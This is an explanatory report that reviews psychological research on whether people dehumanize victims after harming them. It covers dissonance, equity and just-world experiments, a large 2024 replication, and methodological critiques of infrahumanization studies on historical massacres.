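# Dehumanization as a justification for harm already done

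## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Dehumanization is seeing or treating people as less than fully human, by denying them mental capacities or by likening them to animals or objects. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied it as a cause of cruelty. A smaller body of research examines the reverse claim, that people do harm, or learn that their group did, and only afterwards come to see the victim as less than human, because that makes the harm easier to live with. Researchers have looked for this pattern in meat eaters, citizens of countries with a colonial past, and the accounts of killers in Rwanda.

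Suppose a manager presents a junior colleague's work as his own, and she misses a promotion as a result. Until then he thought well of her. A month later he tells a friend that she was never much good and that she isn't the type to take things to heart. The first remark is derogation, which means lowering one's opinion of a person. The second is mind denial, which means rating a being as less able to think, feel or suffer than one otherwise would. Both remarks make the manager's conduct look better, but only mind denial is a form of dehumanization.

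The observation dates back at least to AD 98, when the Roman historian Tacitus wrote in the *Agricola*, a life of his father-in-law, that it is "human nature to hate the man whom you have injured" (Church and Brodribb translation, hosted by Fordham University). The injured man was Agricola, a successful general. The emperor Domitian's circle had pressed him into declining a provincial governorship, and Domitian then withheld the salary that usually went with the post. Quotation sites such as WIST leave out the exception that Tacitus describes next, which is that Domitian, despite his temper, softened because Agricola was moderate and prudent. Tacitus's remark is about derogation, since his verb, *odisse*, means to hate, and one can hate a man without doubting that he has a mind. Much of the difficulty in the modern research lies in telling derogation and dehumanization apart.

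### The steps of the claim

The modern claim is a causal one, and it runs like this:

1. A person harms someone, or learns that their own group did.
2. The knowledge is uncomfortable, since most people think of themselves as decent.
3. The person's view of the victim changes. The victim now seems to feel less, or think less, or to be a little like an animal.
4. The discomfort falls, because hurting such a being seems a smaller wrong.
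5. Possibly, further harm then comes more easily.

Each step can happen without the next. People who harm someone may feel no discomfort if they believe the victim deserved it. If they do feel discomfort, they may apologise instead of thinking less of the victim, or they may think less of the victim and still feel just as bad. A study that finds people think less of a victim after harming them is therefore evidence for step 3 only. Calling the change a *justification* also requires evidence for steps 2 and 4.

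Step 5 is the most speculative. Elliot Aronson, a social psychologist, illustrates it with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in UC Santa Cruz's *New book Mistakes Were Made (But Not By Me) explains how self-deception*, which covers the 2007 book on self-justification he wrote with Carol Tavris. Two-thirds of Milgram's participants gave another person what they believed were life-threatening electric shocks. Aronson thinks almost all of them would have refused if Milgram had asked for 450 volts at the start. But Milgram began with a small shock and raised the voltage gradually, and Aronson thinks the participants justified each increase before they met the next one. That is plausible, but the rising voltage doesn't establish it. An experimenter was also telling participants to continue, and they could have obeyed without thinking less of the person they were shocking.

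### The rival claim, and why correlations cannot settle it

The more common claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), is that dehumanizing thoughts come before the harm and help people overcome their inhibitions against violence. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, for example, argues that humans have an automatic inhibition against killing other humans, and that thinking of some people as subhuman is one way to disable it. By contrast, the sociologist Aliza Luft holds that participants in genocide often begin by seeing their victims as fully human and increasingly dehumanize them as they adapt to killing. Other writers hold that killers keep up dehumanizing thoughts during the violence to limit their distress and guilt. These accounts are compatible, since a killer could need dehumanizing thoughts to begin and need them again afterwards for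 a different reason.

A survey of prison guards might find that those who beat prisoners most often also rate prisoners lowest on the capacity to feel pain. This correlation would appear whether the low opinion led to the beatings or the guards formed it afterward to excuse them. It would also appear if a harsh prison produced both, because guards there get orders to hit prisoners and hear contemptuous talk about them all day.

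Real findings have the same problem. Kteily and Bruneau reported in 2017 that the more Americans endorsed the claim that Arabs are "less than human", the more hostile they were to Arab immigration. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, cite this among the lab-based work that links dehumanization to hostility. But people who are already hostile may adopt a dehumanizing claim to defend their hostility. To tell whether dehumanization leads to hostility or serves to defend it, a researcher has to control either the harm or the timing. One way is to randomly assign people to do some harm, or to read that their group did it, and then ask what they think of the victim. Ratings from before the harm also help, because they show whether anyone's view changed.

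### Why the view of the victim would change

Researchers most often turn to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, or of acting against one's beliefs. Festinger likened it to hunger because it varies in strength and people act to reduce it, which they often do by changing a belief. In a well-known 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had participants do a dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to praise it in public. The participants paid $1 shifted their real opinion of the task more. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to say something untrue, while the participants paid $1 had little excuse and so came closer to believing what they had said.

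Applied to harm, the theory predicts that the better a person's excuse for hurting someone, the less that person should need to think badly of the victim. A manager whose boss ordered him to take the credit should revise his view of his colleague less than one who chose to take it. Consistent with this, dissonance effects in later experiments depended on people having acted freely and on an unwanted result that they could have foreseen. The theory is therefore hard to apply to group harm, since a student reading about a massacre from a century ago neither chose it nor could have foreseen it. Later dissonance researchers argue that people can feel dissonance on behalf of fellow group members, and the claim about groups needs an extension of this kind.

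There is also decent evidence that discomfort drives the change of belief. In 1974 Zanna and Cooper had participants take a pill and then write an essay against their own opinions. Half were told that any tension they felt came from the pill, and only the other half changed their opinions. A study of harm could use the same method. If people can attribute their unease to a pill, their view of the victim should not change.

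Dissonance theory doesn't specify which belief a person will change. The manager could decide that the work was really his, or that the promotion was no great loss to her. He could also admit what he did. According to a review of Tavris and Aronson's book for NACADA (2016), an association of academic advisers, people who hurt someone frequently blame the victim, and so go on believing that they are good. Dissonance theory could therefore be entirely right even if nobody ever denied a victim's mind, so the many experiments on dissonance only weakly support the claim that people deny their victims' minds.

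The psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, gives the other main account. People judge their conduct against their own moral standards, he argues, and the prospect of condemning themselves ordinarily keeps them from cruelty. Moral disengagement is the switching off of that self-condemnation, and Bandura locates it at four points:

- the act, which people can recast as serving a worthy cause or hide behind a phrase like "collateral damage";
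- their own part in it, which they can hand over to an authority or spread across a group;
- the consequences, which they can ignore or play down;
- the victim, whom they can dehumanize or blame.

Bandura considers redefining the harmful act as acceptable the most powerful of these mechanisms, so even in his theory, a changed view of the victim is not the main way people justify harm.

Bandura's account is also mostly about what happens before the harm. He writes that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same 1999 paper for the idea that dehumanizing thoughts help people cope with violence they have already committed. Both readings make sense, since whatever blocks self-condemnation before an act could presumably quiet it afterward. But because the theory fits either order, it can't be used to determine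 whether the dehumanization or the harm came first. Festinger's theory is a little more useful here because it starts from something a person has done and requires that the person then felt bad.

Bandura puts dehumanizing victims and blaming them at the same point in his scheme, but this report needs to separate them. Blaming someone means treating her as an agent who could have acted otherwise, which credits her with considerable mental capacity. The philosopher Kate Manne similarly argues that only a human being can sensibly be an enemy, a rival or a traitor. A perpetrator who says "she brought it on herself" may therefore be derogating the victim while attributing more mental capacity to her than he did before.

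### What researchers measure

Studies of the claim mostly use one of two measures. One is ratings of mental capacities, in which participants judge how far a being can do or feel various things. Heather Gray and colleagues found in 2007 that these judgements vary along two dimensions. Agency covers planning and pursuing goals, and experience covers feelings, emotions and other subjective states. People commonly rate humans above other animals on agency and above inanimate objects on experience. Mind denial means rating a victim lower on either dimension than one otherwise would. Participants can deny one dimension without denying the other. Denying experience seems more useful for easing guilt, because harm matters less to a being that feels little.

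The other measure uses emotions. Around 2000, Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues distinguished primary emotions, which people commonly think humans share with other animals (fear, anger, joy), from secondary emotions, which people commonly think only humans have (remorse, hope, nostalgia). Leyens's term infrahumanization means attributing fewer secondary emotions to another group than to one's own. Participants rate how much members of a group typically feel each emotion on a list, and the researcher compares the answers for the two kinds. Participants probably don't notice that the study is about humanness, which is an advantage of this method. The purpose of the Ascent scale, from 2015, is obvious by comparison, because participants rate how "evolved" a group is using a drawing that runs from an ape-like figure to a modern human.

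Derogation differs from a low score on either measure because it concerns how good or likeable a person is, and leaves open how much goes on in their head. If the manager comes to see his colleague as a resentful schemer, he thinks badly of her but still credits her with planning and with a secondary emotion, resentment. In practice, derogation and dehumanization are hard to separate. Florence Enock, Harriet Over and colleagues argue that the standard emotion measures don't distinguish denying humanness from attributing antisocial traits, because people credit their own group with nice qualities and other groups with nasty ones, whether or not the qualities are uniquely human. In a doctoral thesis, Brennan found that attributing undesirable traits to people predicted harm and that denying them uniquely human traits did not. Jeroen Vaes, who works in the infrahumanization tradition, has published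 a reply, and the dispute continues. For now, a low score for secondary emotions is good evidence of dehumanization only if the researcher has also accounted for how likeable those emotions are and for their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are to feel).

### Four questions for every study

A result for people who did the harm themselves need not hold for people whose country did it, or for onlookers. Someone who hurt a stranger an hour ago has their own act to justify. Someone reading about what their country did has at most a share in the harm, and an onlooker has no part in it.

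A test of the claim depends on whether people rated the victim before, during or after the harm. A low rating from someone about to do harm fits the rival claim, that dehumanization gives permission. Ratings are harder to interpret when the harm goes on for years. A slaveholder, or a person who eats meat every day, has already done harm and will do it again, so a single rating can't show whether dehumanization justifies the past harm or permits the next.

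What did they rate? It may have been mental capacities, emotions or plain liking, and authors sometimes write "dehumanization" for all of them.

One test of the claim is whether guilt falls when people dehumanize the victims. For harm by a group, researchers usually measure collective guilt, which people can feel for what their group did even if they took no part. *Not quite human* (Castano and Giner-Sorolla, 2006) proposed that infrahumanizing victims helps people recover their "psychological equanimity", but in its experiments collective guilt and infrahumanization both rose, and the two were uncorrelated. This result is hard to interpret. If the guiltiest people have the most reason to change their view of the victims, and changing it relieves their guilt, the two effects could cancel out in a single measurement. Testing for relief requires at least two measurements of guilt, or a comparison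 group with no chance to revise its view.

Even with good answers to all four questions, a study can mislead if it compares the wrong people. The obvious design does this by comparing participants who read that their group harmed some people with participants who read nothing about harm. The first group may see the victims differently for reasons unrelated to easing a conscience. Someone who reads that a flood has wrecked a town will expect its people to feel more fear and less hope, whoever was to blame, and hope is a secondary emotion. Onlookers may also think less of people simply for being victims.

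For this reason Brennan and colleagues treat a different comparison as crucial. Some participants read that their own group caused the victims' suffering, while others read that an unrelated third party caused the same suffering. If people dehumanize to live with what their side did, the first set of readers should attribute less humanity to the victims than the second. The researchers must also check that the first set feels more responsible, because otherwise the comparison doesn't test the claim. A third set of participants, who read about the same people with no mention of harm, is still useful because a story with a clear outside villain may raise sympathy for the victims. Without that baseline, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from dehumanization in the first set or added sympathy in the second.

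## Thinking less of a person one has just hurt

Experimenters can control harm most directly by having participants inflict it. In the early 1960s, several American psychologists got students to insult other students, or to give them what they believed were electric shocks, and then asked them what they thought of the people they had hurt. Nearly all of this work concerns derogation.

### Insults and electric shocks

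Keith Davis and Edward Jones published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1960. Each participant listened to an interview with another student and then read him a hurtful evaluation that the experimenters had written. Some participants agreed to do this after hearing that they could refuse, while others had no say. Some also expected to meet the student afterwards, when they could explain that they hadn't meant it. Davis and Jones found that only participants who had chosen to read the evaluation and had no chance to take it back came to like the student less.

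Dissonance theory requires both halves of this result. The participants who had no say had an excuse, like the manager whose boss ordered him to take the credit. The chance to explain lets the speaker cancel the insult. If he can tell the student ten minutes later that it was part of an experiment, he has hardly hurt him and has little to justify. The theory therefore makes a fairly specific prediction, that his opinion of the student should fall only when he has neither an excuse nor a way to undo the act. If saying nasty things about someone were enough to lower the speaker's opinion of them, he would like the student less whether or not he had a choice.

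Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and other dissonance researchers soon came to treat choice as necessary for attitude change, according to *Cognitive Dissonance*, a history from the open-research organisation FORRT. In a typical experiment, reported in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* (1973), 108 women told a waiting participant that a dull task was interesting. The dissonance effect appeared only when the lie had bad consequences and the women had been free not to tell it. According to *When dissonance is reduced* (1975), people who had changed their attitude because they expected bad consequences did not change it back when they learned there were none. If opinions of victims behave the same way, a chance to apologise may come too late once the harm-doer has revised his opinion.

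In Brock and Buss's 1962 experiment, students gave another student electric shocks and came to underestimate how much the shocks hurt. This is the early result closest to mind denial, but a person can think a shock was mild without thinking the victim is less capable of pain. In Bandura's scheme, the students were playing down the consequences, which is separate from dehumanizing the victim.

David Glass (1964) also used shocks but measured liking. Students with high self-esteem turned against the person they had shocked more than students with low self-esteem did. This fits the idea that harming someone is uncomfortable because most people think of themselves as decent. A person with a poor opinion of himself would have less to explain. *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* (Greenwald and Ronis, 1978) points out that Festinger had written about consistency among beliefs, while later versions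 of his theory could be read as describing a need to preserve self-esteem, which was arguably a different theory. The claim about victims depends on the later version, because hurting a likeable person contradicts little unless one also believes that one is not the sort of person who does that.

The studies by Davis and Jones and by Glass asked harm-doers how much they liked the victim, and one can dislike a man without thinking that he deserved an electric shock. Yet psychologists often describe these results as showing that harm-doers persuade themselves the victim deserved it. Lerner and Simmons (1966) did so in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, citing both studies among others.

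In Stanley Milgram's obedience research, the idea that the victim deserved to be hurt comes up only in participants' remarks. Participants thought they were shocking a "learner", who was actually working for Milgram (*Behavioral Study of Obedience*, 1963). In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram wrote that many participants harshly devalued the learner as a result of acting against him, and that comments such as "He was so stupid and stubborn he deserved to get shocked" were common. He thought that once they had acted against the man, they needed to see him as unworthy.

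That is very close to the claim, and it includes a judgement about the learner's mind. Calling him stupid implies that he is less able to think, though calling him stubborn implies that he has a will of his own. However, the remarks are weak evidence because they don't show whether the participants who gave the most shocks thought the least of him. A participant who had just spent half an hour correcting a man's mistakes might also call him stupid without having anything to justify.

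### Paying the victim back

Equity theory, which Elaine Walster, Ellen Berscheid and G. William Walster set out in 1973, treats repaying a victim and thinking less of her (derogation) as two ways a harm-doer can make the relationship seem fair again. According to the theory, people consider a relationship fair when what each person gets out of it is in proportion to what each puts in. Someone who has cheated a partner can restore the proportion by giving something back. He can also decide that she never contributed much and so received about what she should have. *Derogation of a victim*, an entry in the online catalogue of academic theories TheoryHub, describes this second solution as devaluing the victim's "inputs". Equity theorists expected people to prefer restitution where they could make it.

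People who have hurt someone are more likely to compensate the victim if what they can offer matches the harm. In a 1967 experiment, Berscheid and Walster had women play a game in which another woman lost out because of them, and then a second game in which they could award her a bonus. They were more likely to award it when it was enough to cover her loss than when it was too small or too large. A bonus that is too small doesn't make up for the harm, and one that is too large creates a new unfairness in the other direction. Berscheid and Walster inferred that a victim who exaggerates her suffering may get less, because the person who harmed her concludes that no available compensation would be enough.

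The theory predicts that people who have hurt someone will compensate the victim instead of derogating them when a fitting repayment is within reach, and will be more likely to derogate them when it isn't. Berscheid and Walster's data support only the part about repayment. If the theory is right, the worst harms, such as killing someone, are the most likely to end in derogation because nobody can repay them.

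### Onlookers think less of victims too

Lerner and Simmons wanted to know how people who have done nothing wrong come to terms with suffering around them. They told 72 female students that they would study emotional cues, then had them watch another student try to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and apparently receive painful shocks for her mistakes. She was an accomplice giving what Lerner and Simmons called "a very effective performance" on a ten-minute videotape. They designed the experiment to keep the observers from feeling responsible for her and to make it hard to blame her, since anyone would make mistakes on that task.

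The observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. Lerner and Simmons subtracted the rating that each observer had earlier given herself, so a negative score means that she found the victim less attractive than herself. In an earlier experiment with similar students, the lowest average had not gone below −10, even for a person who had harmed the raters somewhat. The groups in this experiment differed in what they believed about the victim:

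| What the observers believed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Their vote had succeeded, and she would now earn money instead | −5.1 |
| The tape was an old one, and she was fine | −11.1 |
| The experiment was over | −12.9 |
| They had voted on what would happen to her next, but did not know the result | −25.2 |
| She was about to go through another session | −25.8 |
| She had agreed to the shocks so that they could get course credit | −34.0 |

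Lerner's explanation is that people need to believe in a just world, one in which people get what they deserve. An innocent person who goes on suffering threatens this belief, and observers can protect it by deciding that she has little worth as a person. The scores mostly fit this explanation, although on this measure the group that expected more shocks did not differ reliably from the group that thought the experiment was over. In the two groups that voted, nearly all the observers had chosen to pay the victim instead of shocking her. Lerner and Simmons reasoned that if dissonance caused the derogation, voting to help her should be enough to prevent it. But observers stopped derogating her only when they knew that she would be all right.

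Observers who wrote negative comments about the experiment gave the victim an average score of −5.2, against −24.4 for those who wrote positive ones. It seems that condemning the experiment left observers with less need to condemn the victim. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, since observers who liked the victim from the start would have had more reason to find the experiment cruel.

A rival explanation is that the observers did feel guilty. They were earning course credit while someone else got shocks, and in the group with the lowest score, the victim was suffering specifically so that they could earn it. That made them about as responsible as an onlooker can be. But Lerner and colleagues later found that observers who had no part in the experiment, and so no reason to feel guilty, also thought less of the victim. Another objection is that it's reasonable to think less of somebody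 who sits through painful shocks when she could leave. However, Lerner found in a later study that observers thought well of people who agreed to suffer but then didn't have to.

These results are a problem for the harm-doer experiments, because anyone who hurts a person also sees that person get hurt. A student who gives shocks and then dislikes the victim may be justifying himself, or he may be reacting to the sight of a victim, as Lerner's observers did. Comparing him with a student who gave no shocks can't separate these explanations. Davis and Jones's design does better, since the participants who had no choice said the same insulting words to the same student. If only the participants who had a choice turn against him, seeing a victim can't be the whole explanation. The case for self-justification therefore depends heavily on the effect of choice.

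Derogating a victim also doesn't seem to stop people from feeling they owe the victim something. In *Justification and compensation*, 136 female students watched a woman receive apparent shocks under conditions that earlier work had found to produce a lot of derogation. Some could compensate her before rating her personality, and others only afterwards. Students who had seen her suffer gave more than a control group did, whether or not they had derogated her first. Someone convinced that the victim deserved to suffer should see less to make up for. These students were onlookers, and people who cause harm may differ, but the result is a reason to doubt that a low opinion of the victim serves as a justification.

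### The choice effect in 39 laboratories

Most of the evidence that choice matters comes from small experiments, and a very large one in 2024 did not find an effect of choice. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Induced compliance means getting people to argue against their own view, a standard way of producing dissonance. The team modeled their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten students in each condition and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. An ordinary effect in social psychology is 0.3 or 0.4. Vaidis and colleagues registered their design and main analyses before collecting the data, and had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting even small effects.

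In almost every laboratory the topic was a rise in tuition fees. A third or so of the students wrote arguments for the rise after a reminder that they were free to refuse. Others wrote the same arguments on the experimenter's instruction. The rest were also free to refuse, but they suggested other topics for a university committee to look into. Most had given their opinion of the fee rise in a survey at least a week earlier. The averages were as follows:

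| | For the rise, free to refuse | For the rise, instructed | Other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

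Students with a choice felt freer but were no more favourable to the fee rise than students without one. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, which excludes the effects of half a standard deviation or more that earlier meta-analyses reported. Students who argued for the rise were more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and were also more uncomfortable.

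Vaidis and colleagues concluded that freedom of choice does not reliably change attitudes in this procedure, and that this raises serious doubts about earlier findings from it. They did not conclude that dissonance theory is false. The effect of arguing against one's own view is consistent with versions of the theory that stress inconsistency over choice, but also with the simpler idea that people who spend five minutes thinking up arguments for something find some of them convincing. The discomfort ratings don't show which explanation is right. Students who felt more uncomfortable while arguing for the rise ended up less favourable to it, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort changed people's minds. They were cautious about these results because they hadn't designed the study to test the role of discomfort, and because dissonance researchers disagree about how discomfort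 and attitude change should be related.

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, defending the theory, replied that the students with supposedly low choice rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Perhaps these students also felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups would change their minds equally. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered for the replication team. They agreed that the rating was high by past standards, but found nine earlier studies in which it was even higher and whose authors had all interpreted their results as supporting the theory.

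Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* and found that students who argued for the unwelcome policy shifted their attitudes only if they reported feeling free. The theory predicts this, but the finding is a correlation within the groups. Sleegers and colleagues noted that students strongly against higher fees may have felt less free while writing and also been less likely to change their attitudes.

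Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students might have blamed their unease on the pandemic, and that a short unrelated task at the start of the session could have weakened the effect. But blaming the pandemic should also have wiped out the effect of arguing for the rise, and it didn't. People outside the laboratory are nearly always in the middle of some task, such as washing dishes. If an unrelated task is enough to stop dissonance, dissonance can't explain much of what people do after hurting each other.

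The objection about the middle of the scale is the best of these. If dissonance begins once people feel moderately free, the replication never tested a group without it. The case would then depend on the older experiments, which are weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay procedure and varied choice. These averaged about 17 people per condition, whereas a study needs 86 to have a reasonable chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology. None was registered in advance. They include Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment, which had ten people per condition, so the evidence that discomfort causes people to change their beliefs is less secure than it long seemed.

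None of this tested opinions of a victim. An essay about fees hurts fellow students only remotely, and perhaps people justify cruelty to someone's face more readily than an essay they disagree with. Still, Davis and Jones's result, like the one that failed, depends on participants with a choice changing their minds more than those without. If that difference disappears, there is a simpler explanation for their result: participants who read aloud a list of another student's faults may be persuaded by it. The shock experiments avoid this problem because pressing a switch supplies no arguments, but they need another way to rule out the ordinary dislike of victims that Lerner and Simmons found.

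### An experiment that measured dehumanization

A thesis at California State University, Sacramento, tested whether people dehumanize someone they have just harmed to relieve the dissonance between what they did and their view of themselves as moral. The 113 participants did a task about taste preferences and first impressions with a fictitious partner from the university's business college. Some behaved aggressively towards the partner during the task. The experiment also varied whether participants had their own morality in mind and whether they believed the partner was a Republican.

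The results did not support the hypotheses. The author suggests that participants may have been suspicious of the set-up, which is quite possible because their partner did not exist. The experiment was also small for its design. It varied three factors in two ways each, which made eight groups of about 14 people, so it could easily have missed an effect that depended on people thinking about their own morality. It is weak evidence against the claim, but the older experiments don't provide the missing support, because they didn't examine how people saw the victim's mind.

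Brock and Buss came closest to testing whether people deny the mind of someone they have just hurt, but they asked about the shocks that the participants themselves had given. A participant who wants to feel better can call those shocks mild without thinking the victim any less capable of pain. A small change would have tested for mind denial. The experimenter could have asked how much the victim would suffer from a burned hand or the death of a friend, which the participant had nothing to do with. It would be mind denial if participants who had chosen to give shocks expected him to suffer less than both participants who had no choice and people who had only watched did. It would also matter whether their guilt then fell and whether they had come to see themselves differently, since some research suggests that people who do harm see *themselves* as less human.

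## Denying complex emotions to peoples one's own group has killed

Research on harm between groups comes closer to measuring dehumanization than the shock experiments did, because psychologists have asked participants which emotions the victims feel. Participants read that their own people killed members of another group, sometimes generations ago, and then rate that group. They haven't hurt anyone themselves, though. The two most influential papers of this kind contain five experiments in total.

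### Aliens, Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans

Castano and Giner-Sorolla first had participants read an invented scenario about humans and extraterrestrials. In one version, humans were responsible for killing a large number of the aliens, and in the other they were not. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much the aliens experienced each of 59 emotions. Those who read that humans were responsible gave the aliens lower ratings for uniquely human emotions.

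Because the species is invented, no participant arrives with a stereotype of it or a family story about who started the war. But aliens aren't human, so a participant could reasonably doubt that they feel nostalgia. The experiment is informative only because the two sets of readers guessed differently about this.

The other two experiments used real history. British participants rated Aboriginal Australians, and white Americans rated Native Americans. Again, participants who had read about their own group's mass killing of these peoples infrahumanized them more.

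As with Lerner's observers, readers might think less of victims whoever was to blame. In *Back to basics*, a review of dehumanization and human rights violations, Zlobina, Bettinsoli and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which people dehumanized the homeless and medical patients when they saw them suffer, and suggest that this protects onlookers from stress and emotional exhaustion. People reading about a massacre could dehumanize the victims for the same reason, even if they feel no guilt.

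Castano and Giner-Sorolla compared deaths that the participants' group had caused with deaths it had not caused. They reported more infrahumanization only among participants whose group had done the killing, so knowledge of the deaths alone can't explain the increase.

The comparison isolates responsibility only if the two accounts are otherwise alike. Readers may well expect a people attacked by invaders to feel hatred and resentment, and a people struck by an epidemic to feel sorrow. Brennan and colleagues later kept the harm the same in both accounts and did not find the effect.

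Even that design doesn't rule out another explanation. Learning that one's country committed a massacre hurts one's self-image, and people might react by thinking less of foreigners in general. Researchers could test this by having British participants read about Aboriginal deaths and then asking them about Norwegians as well. If participants denied Norwegians hope and remorse too, they would be defending their pride by thinking less of outsiders generally, and the claim that people deny these emotions to victims in particular would need a different kind of evidence.

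### How researchers score the emotions

Leyens and colleagues compared the average ratings that students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain gave to primary and secondary emotions. Each group thought secondary emotions were more typical of its own people but attributed primary emotions about equally to both groups, according to *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* (Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, 2023).

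Castano and Giner-Sorolla instead treated humanness as a matter of degree. They scored each emotion on how uniquely human people consider it, using ratings that Stéphanie Demoulin and colleagues published in 2004, and on how typical of the victims their own participants thought it was. They then fitted a straight line that predicts typicality from humanness. A negative slope means that the more uniquely human an emotion is, the less people think the victims feel it, and a more negative slope means more infrahumanization.

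Here is an example with five emotions. All the numbers are invented.

| Emotion | How uniquely human (1 to 5) | Typical of victims, own group not responsible (1 to 5) | Typical of victims, own group responsible (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Joy | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Surprise | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Hope | 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Remorse | 5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| **Slope** | | **−0.1** | **−0.3** |

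Subtracting the average humanness, 3, from each emotion's humanness gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For readers whose group was not responsible, multiplying each difference by the emotion's typicality and adding the results gives −7.6 − 3.2 + 0 + 3.0 + 6.8 = −1.0. Dividing this by the sum of the squared differences (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10) gives a slope of −0.1. The same steps give a slope of −0.3 for readers whose group was responsible, which means that typicality falls by 0.3 points for each extra point of humanness. The effect of responsibility is the difference between the two slopes, −0.2.

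The pleasant and unpleasant emotions in this list balance out. If readers merely thought the victims were more miserable, they might lower joy and hope by half a point and raise fear and remorse by the same amount, and the slope would not change. If most of the uniquely human emotions in the list were pleasant, the same readers would appear to be infrahumanizing the victims.

A slope of this kind can be reliable across emotions even when it is based on rather few people. In one of their studies, Brennan and colleagues followed the 2006 analysis plan, averaging each emotion's ratings over all participants and then treating the emotions as the observations. In such an analysis, 59 emotions give 59 data points, however many people took part. More participants make each average more stable, but a small or unusual group of students can still shift many of the averages at once.

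### What a negative slope leaves open

Strictly speaking, a researcher can't measure infrahumanization without ratings of both groups. Brennan and colleagues point out that neither the second of the 2006 experiments nor their own slope study asked about the participants' own group. In both, the slope was negative in every condition, even when the participants' group had done nothing wrong. Participants may already have infrahumanized the other group, or they may equally have believed that everyone feels fear more often than nostalgia, which would have given their own group a negative slope too. The change in slope between conditions can still support the claim, but the slope alone is weak evidence for it.

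Secondary emotions also differ from primary ones in ways unrelated to being human. Roger Giner-Sorolla, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, notes in his later review that people regard secondary emotions as less visible, more closely tied to morality, more cognitively complex, longer lasting and later to develop in life. Participants who attribute few of them to a group might therefore think it immature or immoral. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues add that participants may be judging a group's situation. They may assume that a disadvantaged people feels shame, resentment and humiliation, which are all secondary emotions. That assumption would make the slope less negative and could hide real infrahumanization, so this ambiguity doesn't always favour the claim.

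Researchers disagree about which emotions are uniquely human and which are shared with other animals. Some treat disgust as shared, and others treat it as uniquely human. Brennan and colleagues call euphoria uniquely human when they introduce the theory, but count it as shared in their experiments because an earlier team had done so. One disputed word matters more in the short lists that most researchers use, where a category may contain only four words, than in a list of 59.

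### Serbs and Bosnian Muslims, Chileans and Indigenous people

Sabina Čehajić, Rupert Brown and Roberto González used a list of this shorter kind in 2009. They asked Serbian participants how far Bosnian Muslims typically felt 16 emotions, four in each of these categories:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human | tenderness, hope, admiration, love | remorse, guilt, shame, resentment |
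| Shared with other animals | happiness, pleasure, euphoria, joy | sadness, disgust, anger, fear |

In one of three conditions, the experimenters drew attention to Serbs' collective responsibility for the genocide of Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s. Participants in that condition attributed uniquely human emotions to Bosnian Muslims to a lesser extent than the other participants did. In the companion experiment, Chileans of European descent rated Indigenous Chileans. Čehajić and colleagues reported the same result among the participants they had encouraged to feel responsible for the harm done by European colonialism.

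These cases are much more realistic than the one with aliens. A Serbian adult in 2009 could remember the war and might know people who fought in it. This makes the reminder more powerful but the ratings harder to interpret. Participants had presumably heard for years that Serbs were guilty and had decided how to answer that charge long before the experiment. A paragraph about responsibility may only have reminded them of that answer.

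Čehajić and colleagues reported that participants reminded of their group's responsibility felt less empathy for the victims. They attributed the drop to dehumanization: people who see the victims as less human feel less for them. If they are right, denying victims complex emotions reduces empathy for them as well as easing the conscience. But people can also lose empathy because they feel accused. A Serb who thinks the world unfairly blames his whole nation may have little sympathy for Bosnian Muslims even if he doesn't doubt that they feel hope or remorse.

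### The results that were not significant

All five experiments depend on a statistical interaction, in which a reminder of responsibility must lower ratings of uniquely human emotions more than it lowers ratings of shared ones. A drop in the ratings of uniquely human emotions isn't enough by itself, because participants might have rated every emotion lower.

Brennan and colleagues re-examined the published figures and found that this interaction was often not significant. Among the 2006 experiments, it was significant in the second but not in the first, for which Castano and Giner-Sorolla reported "p < .06", just above the usual cut-off of .05. In the 2009 paper it was not significant in either experiment, with p-values of .08 and .83. A value of .83 means that if the reminder had no selective effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 83 times in 100.

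Čehajić and colleagues nevertheless tested the separate comparisons within the interaction and reported the pattern they had predicted. An invented case shows why statisticians advise against this. Suppose a reminder lowers the average for uniquely human emotions by 0.4 points and the average for shared emotions by 0.3. In a modest sample, the first drop may be significant while the second falls just short. That would not show that participants denied the victims only uniquely human emotions, because the two drops differ by just 0.1, which could easily be chance.

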